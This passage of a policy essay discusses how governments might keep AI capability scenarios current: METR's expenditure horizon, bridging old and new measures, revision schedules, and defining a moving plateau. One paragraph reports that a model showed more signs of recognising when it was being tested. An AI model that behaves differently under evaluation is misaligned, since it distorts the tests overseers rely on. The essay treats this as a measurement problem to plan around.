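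Another candidate is the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and a human expert achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Budgets can grow indefinitely, so the measure won't saturate as a fixed list of tasks does, but so far it has been tried on only one contest and relies on a rough estimate of what the human work cost.

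Tests may also become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. In the passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A signpost based on several measures, including some taken from ordinary use, is harder for such a model to distort.

Planners can prepare for a change of measure by applying both the old and new measures to some of the same items, as statisticians do when they revise a price index. METR did this in January, when it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks. Each trigger should include a successor measure and a rule for switching to it, for example once fewer than ten tasks are longer than the best system's time horizon.

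### How often to revise

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. Even a scenario set updated every year would often contain outdated numbers.

However, frequent revision makes results harder to compare. Climate researchers used one set of scenarios for about nine years, so they could compare thousands of simulations and impact studies that assumed the same emissions. The British office changed its scales and its scenarios between 2023 and 2026. If a department's retraining scheme passed against the first set and failed against the second, the department can't tell whether the scheme got worse or the scenarios became more demanding unless it tests the same version of the scheme against both. Writers who revise after every new model will also react to noise. Lee wrote in April that nobody knew whether the apparent acceleration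 of the previous months was real or a statistical artefact.

The stories and the numbers can change on different schedules. A government could keep its stories for about three years and publish a dated sheet of capability levels every six months, with an extra revision only when a trigger fires. Departments would cite the edition they had used, and the scenario office would test two or three standard policies against both the old and new sets whenever it rewrote the stories.

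For the slowest scenario, the sheet could define the plateau as one doubling above the best system on the day of publication. That keeps the number current, but events can then never refute the scenario, because the plateau moves up every six months. The sheet should therefore list the earlier plateaus and the dates on which AI passed them. After four or five entries, a minister could fairly ask why this scenario is still included.
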